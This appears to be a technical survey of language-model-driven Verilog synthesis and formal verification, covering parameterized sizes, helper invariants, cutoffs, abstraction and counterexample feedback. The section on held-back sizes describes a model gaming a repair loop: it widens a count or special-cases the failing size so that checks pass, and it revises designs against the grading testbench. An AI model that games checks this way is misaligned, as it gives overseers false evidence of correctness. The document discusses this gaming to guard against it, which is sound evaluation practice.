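A script can still find a failure if one exists. It checks n = 1, then n = 2, and so on through the permitted sizes, and reaches the smallest failing size after finitely many checks. If the design is correct at every permitted size, the script runs forever, and a person watching it can never tell whether a violation is still to come.

If a check returns "unknown" at one size, the script should still try larger sizes, because they sometimes have failures that are easier to find. It must not record the undecided size as a pass.

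*Natural Synthesis* applies this procedure to parameterized designs. The 57 competition problems that the researchers described in English come from families whose members differ only in a number, and here they used general specifications that leave the number open. The detector with 27 clients is the largest of ten in its family. For problems of fixed size, the researchers told the model to write the given number directly into the Verilog and not to use a parameter, but for the general specifications they asked it to declare a parameter in the module's header.

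In *Natural Synthesis*, the researchers set the parameter to different values, up to the largest that occurs in the competition for that family, and checked each instance against the specification at the same value. A counterexample from any instance reveals a real fault in the parameterized design, and the researchers returned it to the model for repair. The paper states that passing all these checks does not guarantee correctness for other values.

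The paper is less careful in its introduction to the experiment, which states that the model "can still synthesize correct parameterized Verilog implementations", but the checks support only correctness at the sizes tried. A detector with a five-bit count would pass them all and be counted as solved. The parameterized detector printed in the paper does work at every size because its code treats every client the same way, but passing at the ten competition sizes could not have proved this.

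*Natural Synthesis* also does not specify which sizes below the largest the researchers tried. For the detector, they may have checked every size from 1 to 27 or only the ten in the competition. This matters because a design can pass at a large size and fail at a smaller one.

For example, a detector that stores its count in `$clog2(n)` bits fails when n is a power of two (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) and passes at all other sizes, so a tester who tried 3, 5, 10, 20 and 27 clients would find nothing wrong. Designers constantly use this Verilog function to get the number of bits needed to number n clients from 0 to n − 1, but a count has to reach n. With 27 clients, `$clog2(n)` is 5, and five bits can hold 27. With 16 clients, it is 4, and four bits can hold only 15.

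### Keeping some sizes back for scoring

*Natural Synthesis* describes a single range of sizes, used both to generate counterexamples and to decide whether a design counts as solved. The case for separating these two uses rests on argument rather than experiment.

Suppose a feedback loop checks the detector with the three-bit count at n = 1 to 8 and returns the counterexample at n = 8 to the language model. The correct repair makes the width depend on n, with the declaration `[$clog2(n+1)-1:0]`. But the language model may instead widen the count by one bit, to `[3:0]`. The repaired design is correct for up to 15 clients, so it passes at every size in the loop. If those sizes also determine the score, the design is scored as correct. A check at n = 16 would reveal the same fault.

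A model could also fit the tested sizes more directly by leaving the faulty count in place and adding a special case for n = 8, since Verilog lets a design select different logic depending on a parameter. The loop would again report success. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in systems that revised their designs with the testbench that later graded them. When the checks cover sizes instead of test inputs, each verdict is a sound proof for its size, but the verdicts together can still be misleading about the general design.

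The remedy is to keep some sizes out of the loop and use them only for the final score. Wang recommends such protected evaluation holdouts for hardware agents in general, along with requirements written by someone else and a separate authority over acceptance. Some of the held-back sizes should be larger than any in the loop, which would expose the widened count, and others should fall between the loop's sizes, which would expose special cases. Once a counterexample at a held-back size has gone back to the model, that size is part of the loop and must be replaced with a new one for the next score.

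None of this applies to an engineer who wants a working design and has no score to report. Withholding a known counterexample would only delay the repair. If the company plans to build chips only with 8, 16 or 27 clients, the engineer should check those three sizes, return every violation to the model, and treat proofs at those sizes as enough for those chips.

### Choosing the sizes

Time for checking is limited, so it makes sense to check the sizes at which common mistakes show up. The table below lists the two faulty counts, an arbiter that serves its clients in turn, and a detector that combines its clients in pairs. The arbiter's pointer has `$clog2(n)` bits and returns to client 0 only by overflowing. The detector ignores the last client if it has no partner.

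| Fault | Passes at | Fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Count with three bits | 1 to 7 | 8 and above |
| Count with `$clog2(n)` bits | 1 and sizes that are not powers of two | 2, 4, 8, 16, … |
| Pointer that relies on overflow | 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 1 and sizes that are not powers of two |
| Clients combined in pairs | Even sizes | Odd sizes from 3 |

(At n = 1, `$clog2(n)` is 0 and the declaration becomes `[-1:0]`, which again means two bits. The count of 1 fits into them, but the pointer runs through three clients that do not exist.)

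Powers of two are useful sizes to test because a binary number overflows there. So are the sizes on either side, since they are odd and some designs work only when the overflow happens to fall in the right place. A list of sizes that contains 7, 8 and 9 exposes all four faults.

The smallest permitted size also belongs on the list, because ranges and loops often behave oddly there and the checks are quick. However, a pass at that size can show very little. An arbiter with one client has no pairs that could conflict, so a design that grants every request at once passes. The list therefore also needs the smallest size at which every requirement applies to something, which is two clients for the arbiter.

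One large size can expose faults that depend on a limit in the design. The largest chip the company plans to build is a natural choice, if the checker can finish. For the detector, a reasonable list would be 1 to 5, 7 to 9, 15 to 17, and 27. That makes 12 instances and, with 2n + 1 requirements for each size n, 240 checks. Running the small sizes first is best because a counterexample with eight clients is much easier to read than one with 27.

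This list still misses the bug in the five-bit count, which fails only with 32 or more clients. A fixed width in the Verilog, such as `[4:0]`, is a reason to try 31, 32 and 33. Any other fixed number in a parameterized design is suspect for the same reason. A width of `[15:0]` would need a test with 65,536 clients, which is probably more than the checker can handle, so somebody has to read the code and decide whether the width should depend on n.

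The results should list the sizes tried. Wang proposes that all verification evidence include a record of its configuration and scope. For the detector, this might read "proved at n = 1–5, 7–9 and 15–17, unknown at 27". An engineer who later builds the version with 12 clients can see that nobody has checked that size.

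## Getting a proof when the checks made so far fall short

A design remains unproved if the checker times out at n = 27, or if it has proved the design only for n = 1 to 8. The check that timed out is still a finite problem, which the checker may be able to solve with some help. In the second case, infinitely many sizes remain unchecked even though every check has finished.

| Method | What it can close |
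|---|---|
| Helper invariants proposed by a language model | An unfinished check at a fixed size |
| Stepwise refinement | The same gap, for a new design, by building the proof along with it |
| Cutoffs, abstraction, and invariants proved with n left open | The unchecked sizes |

A proof for every size also covers the instance that timed out. But the methods in the last row work for fewer designs, so an engineer who needs only one size will usually start with those in the first two rows.

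### Helper invariants for a check that timed out

IC3 can time out on a correct design because the invariant it needs is too long to write as clauses about single bits. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *CIll*, illustrate this with a small pipeline, whose registers each have W bits:

```verilog
r1 <= a + b;    r2 <= c;
r3 <= a + c;    r4 <= b;
d1 <= r1 + r2;  d2 <= r3 + r4;
```

The property to prove is that `d1` always equals `d2`. It is true because both registers hold a + b + c from two steps earlier. Induction fails, however, because a state in which `d1` equals `d2` but `r1 + r2` differs from `r3 + r4` makes `d1` and `d2` differ one step later. The design never reaches such a state. Adding the helper assertion `r1 + r2 == r3 + r4` excludes it, and the proof by induction then succeeds.

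IC3 needs many clauses to express the same line. Eight of the 16 combinations of the four registers' lowest bits violate the equation, and each of those needs its own clause. Higher bits also depend on the carries from all the bits below, so the number of clauses grows at least in proportion to 2^W. A person who reads the Verilog can see the equation at once, and a language model may also find it.

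A false helper wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, because the checker has to prove the helper too. This safeguard fails if the language model writes its helper as an assumption, because a false assumption can hide faulty behavior in the design. Su and colleagues therefore forbid `assume` statements and any change to the design or the original assertion, and they count a run that breaks these rules as a failure.

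Their system, CIll, puts each proposal through three checks:

1. Bounded model checking searches for a run that violates the helper, for 15 seconds and at several depths in parallel. The model receives the shortest violation found.
2. A single solver query determines whether the helper excludes the states on which induction last failed.
3. IC3 tries to prove every assertion separately. If it runs out of time, k-induction tries with k = 3, using whatever clauses IC3 has already learned.

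If the third check fails, it produces a new *counterexample to induction*. This is the trace of a failed induction, and it may start in a state that the design never reaches. CIll's prompt includes this explanation and a request for a helper that rules out the trace.

In the third check, each proof may assume that all the other assertions hold. This is sound, and not circular, if the proof relies on the others only at earlier steps. If any assertion ever failed, there would be a first step at which one did. All the assertions would have held before that step, so the proof of the failing assertion would show that it holds at that step too, which is a contradiction.

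Su and colleagues tested CIll with GPT-5.2 on three processor cores that implement RISC-V, an open instruction set. A public framework, RISCV-Formal, supplied 222 checks that the cores carry out their instructions correctly. Three existing configurations of model checkers had five hours for each check and together completed 146. CIll attempted the other 76:

| Core | How it works | Checks left over | Proved with CIll |
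|---|---|---|---|
| NERV | One stage per instruction | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | Several clock steps per instruction | 38 | 38 |
| SERV | One bit at a time | 33 | 0 |

One of the PicoRV32 proofs took six hours, longer than the time limit for the others. Each proof used between 2 and 44 helpers, and the language model's reasoning took most of the time in nearly all of them.

In the eight PicoRV32 checks on multiplication and division, RISCV-Formal replaces the arithmetic with simpler bitwise operations, so a proof covers the control logic around the multiplier but not the multiplication. With real arithmetic, CIll proved none of the eight. It failed on SERV because an addition there takes about one clock step per bit. The shortest run that exposes a false helper can be close to 100 steps long, so the quick first check lets false helpers through.

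Helpers from one proof can be reused in another. Starting from scratch, CIll took over two hours to prove PicoRV32's instruction for adding a constant. It took 20 minutes when the researchers gave it the helpers from ordinary addition, with the signal names adapted by hand.

### Do counterexamples improve the proposals?

Every CIll run returned counterexamples to the model, so the results do not show how much the counterexamples contributed. In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2026) tested a related system with and without them. Their system normally tells the model only which of its lemmas (their word for helpers) hold. When they added counterexamples for the failed lemmas, the models did worse. They suspect the much longer messages were the cause, but give no figures.

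The two papers are consistent with each other. CIll first removes from a trace every value that the failure does not depend on. The model then searches for signals by name and requests specific values, so it never has to read the whole trace. This may avoid the problem that Peled and colleagues had, but neither paper compares results from short and long traces.

The main experiment tested GPT-5 and five versions of Claude on 109 tasks, each pairing a small design with a property. In one arrangement, a model answered the same prompt up to five times, and the system pooled all the lemmas. In the other, the model had up to seven rounds with feedback. A program then listed the lemmas that were inductive by themselves, followed by those that no run of up to 30 steps violated, and discarded the rest. It added lemmas from this list one at a time until they and the property together were inductive.

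This procedure is fast, but it can miss a proof. If a false lemma survives the 30 steps, every later set contains it, and no set with a false lemma can be inductive.

| | Up to seven rounds with feedback | Repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one model | 98 of 109 | 90 of 109 |
| Solved by Claude 4.7 Opus, the best model | 94 | 88 |

These totals count a task as solved if any of five versions of the prompt worked. The prompts contained worked examples, some taken from the 109 tasks, and the models largely copied those answers. Without these tasks and their close variants, the overall success rate was 84 percent.

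To test whether the lemmas were hard to discover, Peled and colleagues chose 31 tasks they considered challenging for current tools and compared their system with three model checkers: Cadence's JasperGold, Synopsys's VC Formal and the open-source rIC3. With an hour per task, their system's best configuration solved 27, JasperGold 25, and the other two 13 each. Together, though, the three checkers solved 30. The language models added only the remaining task, a counter, which they solved in 29 seconds. On this evidence, running a second model checker after a timeout is at least as good as asking a language model. CIll's results are stronger in this respect, because all 43 of its proofs are for checks that three configurations had failed to complete.

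Some of the tasks are instances of one parameterized design, and each size counts as a separate task. An arbiter that serves the longest-waiting client was solved for 4 clients but not for 8 or 16. For the larger sizes, some models wrote lemmas with loops that the assertion language does not allow, although the same lemmas written out client by client would have worked. The proof idea was the same at every size, but the system had to find and check it again each time.

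### Building the proof together with the design

A language model that writes a complete design leaves the invariant for someone else to find. In the system of Li and colleagues, the model has to supply it along the way. The system starts from the contract, the formal specification in Dafny, and replaces it with code piece by piece:

`contract ⊑ version 1 ⊑ version 2 ⊑ … ⊑ code`

The sign ⊑ means that the version on the left allows every behaviour that the version on the right allows. If this holds at every step, the final code satisfies the contract.

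Each step follows one of 26 laws or one of 11 shortcuts derived from them. Each law has a blank for a design decision, a list of conditions, and a mechanical change to the program. The model fills in the blank but never edits the program directly. The software makes the change only after Dafny proves the conditions.

The greatest-common-divisor module shows the process. Its registers `a` and `b` start with two positive numbers, whose divisor must not change.

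- The model chooses a single process and proposes an invariant: the divisor still equals that of the starting values. The task shrinks to one clock step, which may assume the invariant at its start and must restore it at its end.
- The model splits the step into three cases, `a > b`, `a < b` and `a = b`. Dafny confirms that they cover everything.
- For `a > b`, the model requires the sum a + b to fall and proposes `a − b` as the next value of `a`. Dafny confirms both that the sum falls and that the divisor stays the same.
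- The second case mirrors the first. In the third, the registers already hold the answer, so nothing changes.

Written in Verilog, the finished design updates its registers like this:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (a > b)      a <= a - b;
  else if (b > a) b <= b - a;
```

The registers start at 12 and 18, then change to 12 and 6, and then to 6 and 6, so their sum falls from 30 to 18 to 12. A sum of positive whole numbers cannot fall forever, so the registers must eventually become equal. This proves progress as well as safety.

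Li and colleagues also describe a wrong decision, in which the model, before splitting the cases, requires the sum to fall at every step. When both registers hold 6, any new values would have to be positive multiples of 6, so the sum cannot fall below 12. Dafny returns this case as a counterexample, and the system goes back to the previous version and tries another decision. Because the counterexample concerns one decision, the model does not have to work out which part of a finished design is wrong.

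On the 210 benchmark problems without known defects, the designs passed the benchmarks' tests about as often as designs made by simpler methods. The table gives results with Gemini 3.8 Flash first and Gemini 4 Argon second. MAGE, the agent system, could not access the grading testbench here.

| Suite | Problems | One call to the model | MAGE | Stepwise refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | 152 | 145 / 147 | 150 / 150 | 149 / 149 |
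| RTLLM | 42 | 39 / 39 | 39 / 37 | 39 / 38 |
| ChipBench | 16 | 14 / 14 | 14 / 15 | 14 / 14 |
| Total | 210 | 198 / 200 | 203 / 202 | 202 / 201 |

The method adds a proof that each design satisfies its contract. The method used six times as many tokens as a single call with Flash and 13 times as many with Argon. Dafny's proofs took only 4 percent of the running time with Flash and 13 percent with Argon. The proof depends on the laws, Dafny and the final translation into Verilog all being correct.

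The method derives a new design from the contract, so it cannot prove an existing Verilog file whose check timed out. It also handles only one clock at a time. Li and colleagues make no claim about designs whose size parameter has no fixed value.

### Cutoffs for token rings

No program can compute a cutoff for every parameterized design, but mathematicians have proved cutoffs for some families. The best-known result, by Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi, is for token rings, in which n processes form a circle and pass a single token around it in one direction. An arbiter can work this way if each process serves one client and grants access only while it has the token.

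The theorem, as Jacobs and Bloem state it, has four conditions:

- All processes are identical, and passing the token is their only means of communication.
- Every process that receives the token eventually passes it on.
- Only one process moves at a time, except when two of them hand over the token.
- The specification is in LTL without the operator X ("next"), and it makes the same demand of every process, or of every group of processes of a given kind.

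Under these conditions, the requirement holds in rings of every size if and only if it holds in a few small ones:

| The requirement concerns | Ring sizes to check |
|---|---|
| Each process i by itself | 1 and 2 |
| Each process i and its neighbour i + 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Any two processes i and j | 1 to 4 |
| A process i, its neighbour i + 1 and another process j | 1 to 5 |

Intuitively, the rest of the ring is, for process i, a place where the token goes for a while before coming back. One other process can produce the same effect, so two processes are enough. Two processes i and j divide the rest of the ring into two stretches. One extra process can stand for each stretch, so four processes are enough. If i and j are neighbours, only one stretch remains, so three are enough.

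An arbiter must grant every request and never make two grants at once. The first requirement concerns one process at a time and the second concerns pairs, so checking rings of one to four processes proves both for any number of clients.

The third condition excludes ordinary clocked hardware, in which every register updates at every tick. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov, 2014) explains that a process in a clocked ring can count the steps until the token returns and so work out the ring's size. Suppose each process keeps the token for one step and wrongly grants access whenever the token has been away for 100 steps. The arbiter then works in every ring of up to 100 processes and fails in larger ones, so checking rings of up to four processes would miss this failure.

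Bloem and colleagues avoid this problem by proving more than the hardware needs. They let any group of processes move at each step while the others stand still. A clocked ring is the special case in which all processes move at every step, so a proof for the more general system covers it too. The faulty arbiter fails this stricter test with only two processes, because one can take 100 steps while the other holds the token without moving. However, the test also rejects some designs that would work correctly with a common clock.

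This approach produced an arbiter for ARM's AHB, a bus that connects processors, memory and other devices on a chip. The component for one bus user has 14 states, took about an hour to generate, and works in a ring with any number of users. The specification had to be changed because the original requires the arbiter to grant the bus to user 0 immediately if nobody has requested it, but in a ring, user 0's process has to wait for the token first.

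The same theorem could be used to check Verilog written by a language model if the prompt asked for a ring. Somebody would have to confirm that the design consists of n copies of one module, that each copy is connected only to its neighbours and its own client, and that n appears nowhere inside the module. Each copy would also need an extra input that lets the checker pause it. The theorem does not cover the completion detector, because the detector's output combines the bits of all the clients at once.

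Cutoffs exist for other arrangements too. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, derive small cutoffs for stars and for networks in which every process is connected to every other. They also prove that no cutoff exists if processes may choose which direction to send the token. Emerson and Namjoshi, in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems*, consider systems closer to clocked circuits, in which one control process moves in step with any number of identical user processes. An algorithm can decide whether a property holds for these systems at every size.

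### Why cache protocols need another method

In a processor with several cores, each core keeps copies of recently used data in its own cache. A *coherence protocol* prevents a core from reading an old copy after another core has written a new value. The number of caches varies from chip to chip, and the time for a check grows quickly with it. Wyse (2025), in *The Open-Source BlackParrot-BedRock Cache Coherence System*, measured this for a new protocol, BedRock, and a traditional one:

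| Caches | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BedRock | 0.1 s | 0.21 s | 3.1 s | 47 s | 8.9 min | 15.2 hours |
| Traditional | 0.1 s | 0.35 s | 19.9 s | 10.4 min | 9.9 hours | 175 days (estimate) |

BedRock is quicker to check because its directory, the unit that records which cache has which data, handles conflicting requests one at a time. This removes many intermediate states. The simpler design made it possible to check two more caches with about the same effort. But beyond three caches, each additional one still multiplies the time by ten or more. If that continued, a check with 16 caches would take over 100,000 years.

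Wyse checked an abstract model of the protocol, written in the language of the Murphi model checker, with one block of data and one directory. The proofs therefore do not cover mistakes in the Verilog that implements the protocol.

### Replacing most of the clients by one abstract process

Instead of adding caches one by one, an engineer can keep one or two and replace all the rest with a single abstract process. The idea also works for the detector, where it is easier to follow. Here is a version that keeps one client:

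```verilog
module one_client (
  input  clk,
  input  finished,      // the client we keep
  input  othersDone,    // stands for all the others
  output allFinished
);
  reg  seen = 0;
  wire next = seen | finished;
  assign allFinished = next & othersDone;
  always @(posedge clk)
    seen <= allFinished ? 0 : next;
endmodule
```

The checker can give `othersDone` any value at every step, so it covers every sequence of values that the other n − 1 clients could produce in a real detector with n clients. A proof that the output never goes high before this client has signalled therefore holds for a detector of any size, and it holds for each client because the detector treats them all alike. One check of a circuit with a single design register proves both waiting requirements for every n.

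The requirement to report completion fails in this version because the checker can keep `othersDone` low forever, producing a run in which the output never goes high. No real detector behaves like that if its clients keep signalling. The counterexample is *spurious* because it comes from the abstraction, not the design. To remove it, an engineer needs a lemma about the other clients: once all of them have signalled, `othersDone` is high and stays high until the output goes high. The correct detector satisfies this lemma at every size. The detector with the three-bit count violates it at n = 8, so trying to prove the lemma would uncover the fault.

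Ken McMillan developed this kind of reasoning for hardware, and Chou, Mannava and Park turned it into a routine for cache protocols. Sethi, Talupur and Malik (2014), in *Using Flow Specifications of Parameterized Cache Coherence Protocols for Verifying Deadlock Freedom*, show how software builds the abstract process, called Other, from the protocol's rules. In the German protocol, a standard example named after Steven German, the directory grants a cache exclusive access if five conditions hold:

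| Condition | For cache 1 | For Other |
|---|---|---|
| The directory is handling a request for exclusive access | Kept | Kept |
| The request came from this cache | Sender is 1 | Sender is Other |
| The channel to this cache is empty | Kept | Dropped |
| No cache has exclusive access | Kept | Kept |
| No cache has a copy | Kept | Kept |

Other has no memory of its own, so the third condition cannot be evaluated for it. Without that condition, Other can do everything a real cache could, but also some things no real cache could do. For example, the directory could receive a reply from Other to a message the directory never sent.

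The checker then tests the abstract protocol, and an engineer inspects any counterexample. If the counterexample is real, the protocol has a fault. If it is spurious, the engineer writes a lemma that rules it out, adds the lemma to Other's rules as a condition, and has the checker prove the lemma along with the original property. These steps repeat until the checker proves the property and all the lemmas.

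These lemmas are helper invariants, so a language model could propose them, as it does in CIll. But the model should not receive an abstract counterexample as evidence of a fault in its design, because the real protocol may not have such a run. A search at a small fixed size can show whether it does, and the model should be asked for a repair only if the search finds one.

Sethi and colleagues used the method to prove that two protocols never deadlock, for any number of caches. The proof for the German protocol took 217 seconds. The proof for the more complicated Flash protocol took 85 minutes with three real processes and Other. It reused lemmas that Chou and colleagues had written for other properties.

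A direct check for deadlock would have proved nothing, because the abstract protocol can pass it even if the real one deadlocks. The system is deadlocked only if no cache can act, and Other can act in situations where every real cache is stuck. Sethi and colleagues therefore replaced the property with several stronger ones, each requiring particular caches to be able to act. For example, when the directory is idle, every cache must be able to act, and when it is waiting for copies to be deleted, the caches that still have copies must be able to act. Because these properties concern one cache at a time, Other cannot hide a violation. The researchers found the properties by hand, with help from counterexamples from a model with three caches.

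### Finding an invariant on a small instance and proving it for every size

Another way to cover all sizes is to find an invariant that applies to every client and prove it without fixing the number of clients. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for protocols that separate computers use to agree on something. The protocols are written in TLA+, a specification language that can describe a system with any number of participants.

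IC3Syn runs IC3 on a small instance. Ordinary IC3 would exclude each bad state with a clause about individual bits. IC3Syn instead shows the state to a language model and asks for 10 to 15 general statements that exclude it, such as "every server that leads has the current term number". One model checker discards the statements that some reachable state violates, and another admits a statement only if it passes IC3's test for a new clause. If none of the language model's statements are usable, IC3Syn can still exclude the bad states without generalizing from them.

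Cao and colleagues compared this with asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a whole invariant at once. One of their examples is a protocol in which several nodes vote on whether to commit a change. The model made 44 attempts in ten minutes, each with 13 to 26 clauses, and received a counterexample after every failure. Most clauses were right, but the model often included the false claim that the coordinator announces an abort only if some node has not voted yes. The coordinator can also abort because a node crashed after voting yes. The counterexamples showed that the conjunction of the clauses was not inductive, but not which clause to remove. With IC3 choosing one bad state at a time, the same model needed two calls, and the search took less than three minutes.

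| System | Protocols solved, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model | 27 |
| IC3PO, an earlier tool without a language model | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without IC3 | 23 |

Dividing the problem into small questions helped more than using a stronger model. IC3PO was often faster on the protocols it could handle, so the language model was worth using mainly on the hardest three.

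So far the invariant is proved only for the small instance. Its statements begin with "for every server" and mention no number, so they also make sense for larger systems, but there they could be false or not inductive. Cao and colleagues therefore proved each of the 29 invariants again in TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+ that can prove statements for any number of participants. Language-model agents wrote most of these proofs. The longest, for a protocol used in the MongoDB database, has over 3,000 lines, none written by a person. Their correctness does not depend on the author, because TLAPS checks every line.

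Much of this would carry over to Verilog. The detector's invariant, that `heard[i]` is 1 whenever `seen[i]` is 1, has the same general form. The earlier argument for it applies to any single client and doesn't depend on the value of n, so it proves the waiting requirements for every size. In Verilog, a language model could write the invariant once as `(seen & ~heard) == 0`, and the same line would speed up the check of every instance.

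A machine-checked proof for all n, however, needs different tools. The AIGER file that *Natural Synthesis* passes to its checker has a fixed number of wires, so it cannot represent a design whose size is open. Somebody would have to translate the Verilog into a language such as TLA+ or Dafny, and the translation can leave out a fault. In TLA+, for example, a count is normally a whole number with no upper limit. If the detector with the three-bit count were translated that way, its count would continue past 7, and TLAPS could prove the design correct even though the Verilog fails at n = 8. The translation has to make the count return to 0 after 7, as the hardware does. Checking the translation against the Verilog at several sizes, including 8, would catch this particular mistake.

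## Returning a counterexample to the model for repair

In a feedback loop, the language model has to find and correct the fault when a check ends in a violation. In *Iterative Circuit Repair Against Formal Specifications*, Cosler, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to repair a defective circuit so that it satisfies its LTL specification. This improved on the best earlier result for such networks by 11.8 percentage points on problems from the synthesis competition. General-purpose models need no special training for the task, so most of the work now goes into deciding what information to give them.

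### The loop step by step

Here R is the largest number of repairs allowed:

```
design = model writes Verilog from the specification
repairs = 0
repeat:
    if the tools cannot read the design:
        model corrects the syntax, at most three times
        if they still cannot read it: stop, "failed"
    check every guarantee, at every chosen size
    if all are proved:  stop, "proved"
    if none is violated: stop, "unknown"
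    if repairs = R:     stop, "violated"
    design = model repairs it, given a counterexample
    repairs = repairs + 1
```

*Natural Synthesis* allows two repairs. Other systems allow between three and 20 rounds.

A syntax error gives no information about the design's logic, so it makes sense to count these corrections separately. The limit of three comes from *REFORGE* (Hossain, Paria and colleagues, 2026), whose system returns the tool's error message each time. Models correct syntax errors more easily than logical ones. *From Language to Logic* (2026) reports that a model writing assertions corrected 59.3 percent of its syntax failures after feedback, but of the 101 specifications for which the checker had refuted some assertions, only 20 recovered fully.

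If no check finds a violation but at least one is undecided, there is no counterexample to send. Telling the model that the design "failed" could lead it to change a correct design. It is better to give the check more time, try another checker or look for helper invariants. If none of that works, the engineer can ask the model for a design that behaves the same but is easier to check, but should not call this a repair.

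The final report must also distinguish bounded checks from proofs. Hossain and colleagues record the depth of every check for this reason. Of 430 repairs that passed their tests, 140 were fully proved equivalent to the correct design. For the other 290, the checker found no difference but had searched only a limited number of steps, at most 20.

For a parameterized design, a violation at one size is enough reason to ask for a repair. The message should include that size and state that the module has to work at every permitted size, so that the model does not just add a special case for the failing one. The next round checks all the chosen sizes again.

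If the model has claimed that no design can work, the counterexample is a run in which the model's environment fails to break the specification. The model can then improve the environment, or withdraw the claim and write a design.

### Why every check has to run again

A proof applies to one design, and even a one-character edit produces a different one. Take the detector that never clears its record, which violates only the later waits. A model might repair it by letting the output go high only once:

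```verilog
reg done = 0;
assign allFinished = &next & ~done;
always @(posedge clk) begin
  seen <= next;
  if (allFinished) done <= 1;
end
```

After the first report, the output now stays low forever, so the later waits hold, but the design no longer reports later completions, which the earlier version did report. A loop that reran only the failed checks would accept the new design.

With 27 clients, each round requires 55 checks, but a script can reject many bad repairs early. It can first simulate the new design with the inputs from all earlier counterexamples, which takes almost no time, and then rerun the check that failed most recently. If IC3 found an inductive invariant for the old design and the registers it refers to still exist, the checker can also test the three conditions for an inductive invariant on the new design before starting a new search.

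A repair can break behaviour that no requirement covers, and rerunning the checks will not detect this. Hossain and colleagues therefore add a preservation check, which rejects any repair that changes the result in a case the faulty design handled correctly.

### What to send

The two-step counterexample for the detector that never clears its record can reach the model in several forms:

| Feedback | Content for this fault |
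|---|---|
| Bare verdict | The design violates the specification |
| Broken guarantee | After a high output, the output must stay low until client 0 signals |
| Raw trace | Every input, wire and register at steps 0 and 1 |
| Mismatching signals | `allFinished` is 1 at step 1 and should be 0 |
| Suspect code | `seen <= next` |
| Causal account | The output is high at step 1 because `seen` still holds the signals from step 0 |

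An experiment on software requirements compared some of these forms directly. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model answered questions about what a machine must do in a given situation, and a solver checked the answers. The prompt and the solver stayed the same, and only the feedback on rejected answers varied:

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final accuracy |
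|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| The answer is wrong | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

Telling the model only that its answer was wrong barely helped. Telling it which requirement was broken and showing it a concrete failing case each added about 20 points. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), which also studies tasks outside hardware, found that concrete counterexamples helped substantially more than a general request to self-correct or a count of failed tests, and the model needed no more attempts on average.

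Giving the model counterexamples made its proposed invariants worse in experiments by Peled and colleagues, who suspected that the messages had become too long. Hardware traces are especially likely to cause this problem because a large design has thousands of signals, most of them irrelevant to a given failure.

One way to shorten the message is to point the model to the suspect code. Hossain and colleagues rank regions of the code with a formula called the Ochiai score:

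`score = f / √(F × (f + p))`

Here F is the number of failing checks, f is the number of failing checks that exercise the region, and p is the number of passing checks that exercise it. Suppose four checks fail and all four exercise a region. The region scores 4/√16 = 1 if no passing check exercises it, but 4/√64 = 0.5 if 12 passing checks do, because it often works. A single counterexample is not enough to compute this ranking, because the formula also needs passing checks.

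Hossain and colleagues had three models repair 21 faulty designs with three levels of information, for 63 runs at each level. Given only the faulty code, the models produced an acceptable repair in 32 runs. The number rose to 45 when they also received a description of the design's structure, the ranked regions and a short failing trace, and to 51 when a diagnosis of their previous failed attempt was added. The diagnosis helped two of the models but made no difference to Claude Sonnet. The runs with the most information used 47 percent more tokens than those with the least, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

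### Cutting a trace down

A program shortens a trace by working backwards from the wrong value. It finds the statement that computed the value and keeps only the inputs that forced the result. If an AND gate outputs 1, all its inputs must be 1, so the program keeps them all. If the gate outputs 0, a single input that is 0 is enough to explain it. At a register, the search moves back one clock step. It ends at the design's inputs and the registers' starting values.

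For the detector that never clears its record, this gives five entries, even if the detector is part of a much larger chip:

```
allFinished = 11 → 1 at step 1    all bits of next are 1
next        = 11     at step 1    seen is 11, nobody signals
seen        = 11     at step 1    stored from next at step 0
next        = 11     at step 0    seen is 00, both signal
finished    = 11     at step 0    input
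```

The chain shows why the output was high but not why it should have been low, so the feedback must also include the broken guarantee. The chain also cannot show a line that the model omitted. Here the model omitted the line that clears the record, and the chain leads only to the assignment to `seen`, where that line belongs.

A liveness violation has no single wrong step, so the search for the cause starts from a value inside the loop. When the detector with the three-bit count fails at n = 8, the output stays low because `count` is 000 although `next` contains eight 1s, which shows that the count overflowed. The message must also identify the steps that repeat forever.

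A system can let the model query the trace for the parts it needs, instead of shortening the trace in advance. In *SeqFeed*, Du, Niu and colleagues (2026) observed that without values from individual clock steps, a model tends to guess at a cause, edit the code, fail and guess again. They gave models a query language for simulation traces and a tool that traces a signal back through the code. In their example, a circuit adds the numbers 5 and 10 and returns 20. The model queries the values at the step where the circuit accepts the last number, which shows that the running sum was already 10 when it should have been 5. The model then traces the sum back through the code, which shows that the circuit adds a number whenever one is offered, even if the circuit has not accepted it.

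Du and colleagues tested the two tools with simulation traces on 256 designs, and the tools raised the pass rate in all six model settings under equal token budgets. A counterexample from bounded model checking usually has fewer steps to search than a simulation trace, but it can contain just as many signals.

### FormalRTL: building up from verified parts

*FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces how much code a counterexample can involve. Its specification is a reference program in C, which chip companies often write for arithmetic units anyway. The test cases were arithmetic units for 16-bit floating-point numbers and for HiFloat8, an eight-bit format for AI chips.

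A C compiler splits the program into functions and determines which ones call each other. GPT-4.1 writes a short specification for each function. GPT-5 then writes a Verilog module for each function, starting with those that call no others. It also writes a harness that feeds the same inputs to the C function and the Verilog module and asserts that their outputs are equal. If the module needs several clock steps, the harness also specifies when the result must appear. An academic equivalence checker, hw-cbmc, compares the function with the module.

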